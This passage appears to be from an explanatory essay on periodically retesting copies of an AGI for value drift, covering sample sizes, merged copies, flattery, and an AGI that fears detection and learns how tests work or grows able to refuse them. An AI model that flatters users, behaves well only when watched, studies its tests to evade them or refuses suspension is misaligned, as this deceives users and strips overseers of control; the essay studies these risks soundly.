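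Developers would have to test many copies, because copies that start out identical will become different as they have different experiences. If 1 percent of a large number of copies had turned dangerous, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one, though the test would still have to detect it. Byrnes suggests that developers could merge what separate copies learn, which would keep them alike but might also spread one copy's bad habits to the rest. A merged version would therefore need a new test before it was put back into use.

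Retesting should work best against a change that the AGI isn't trying to hide. For example, an assistant that has slowly learned to flatter its users because they react well to it may also flatter the examiner, who could then notice the change. Frequent tests would also limit how long such a fault could do harm, though an AGI running at 1,000 times human speed would still gain about 20 years of experience between weekly tests.

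Another test may reveal nothing new about an agent that behaves well only because it fears getting caught. The agent will pass the tenth test for the same reason it passed the first, and by then it may know much more about how the tests work. Examiners can keep it from remembering a test by testing temporary copies, but they can't easily stop it from learning about tests during its ordinary work.

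Examiners would also have to decide which changes count as failures. Suppose an AGI comes to believe that people badly mistreat farm animals and begins to say so. Its values have drifted from those of the saved copy, which some people would call moral progress and others a malfunction. An examiner who always restored the saved copy would lock in the AGI's earlier values.

A failed test is useful only while people can still act on it. Someone has to be able and willing to suspend the AGI, even if a hospital or a power grid depends on it and a competitor with a less scrupulous system could take its customers. If the AGI has become powerful enough to refuse a test or ignore the result, retesting it will come too late.
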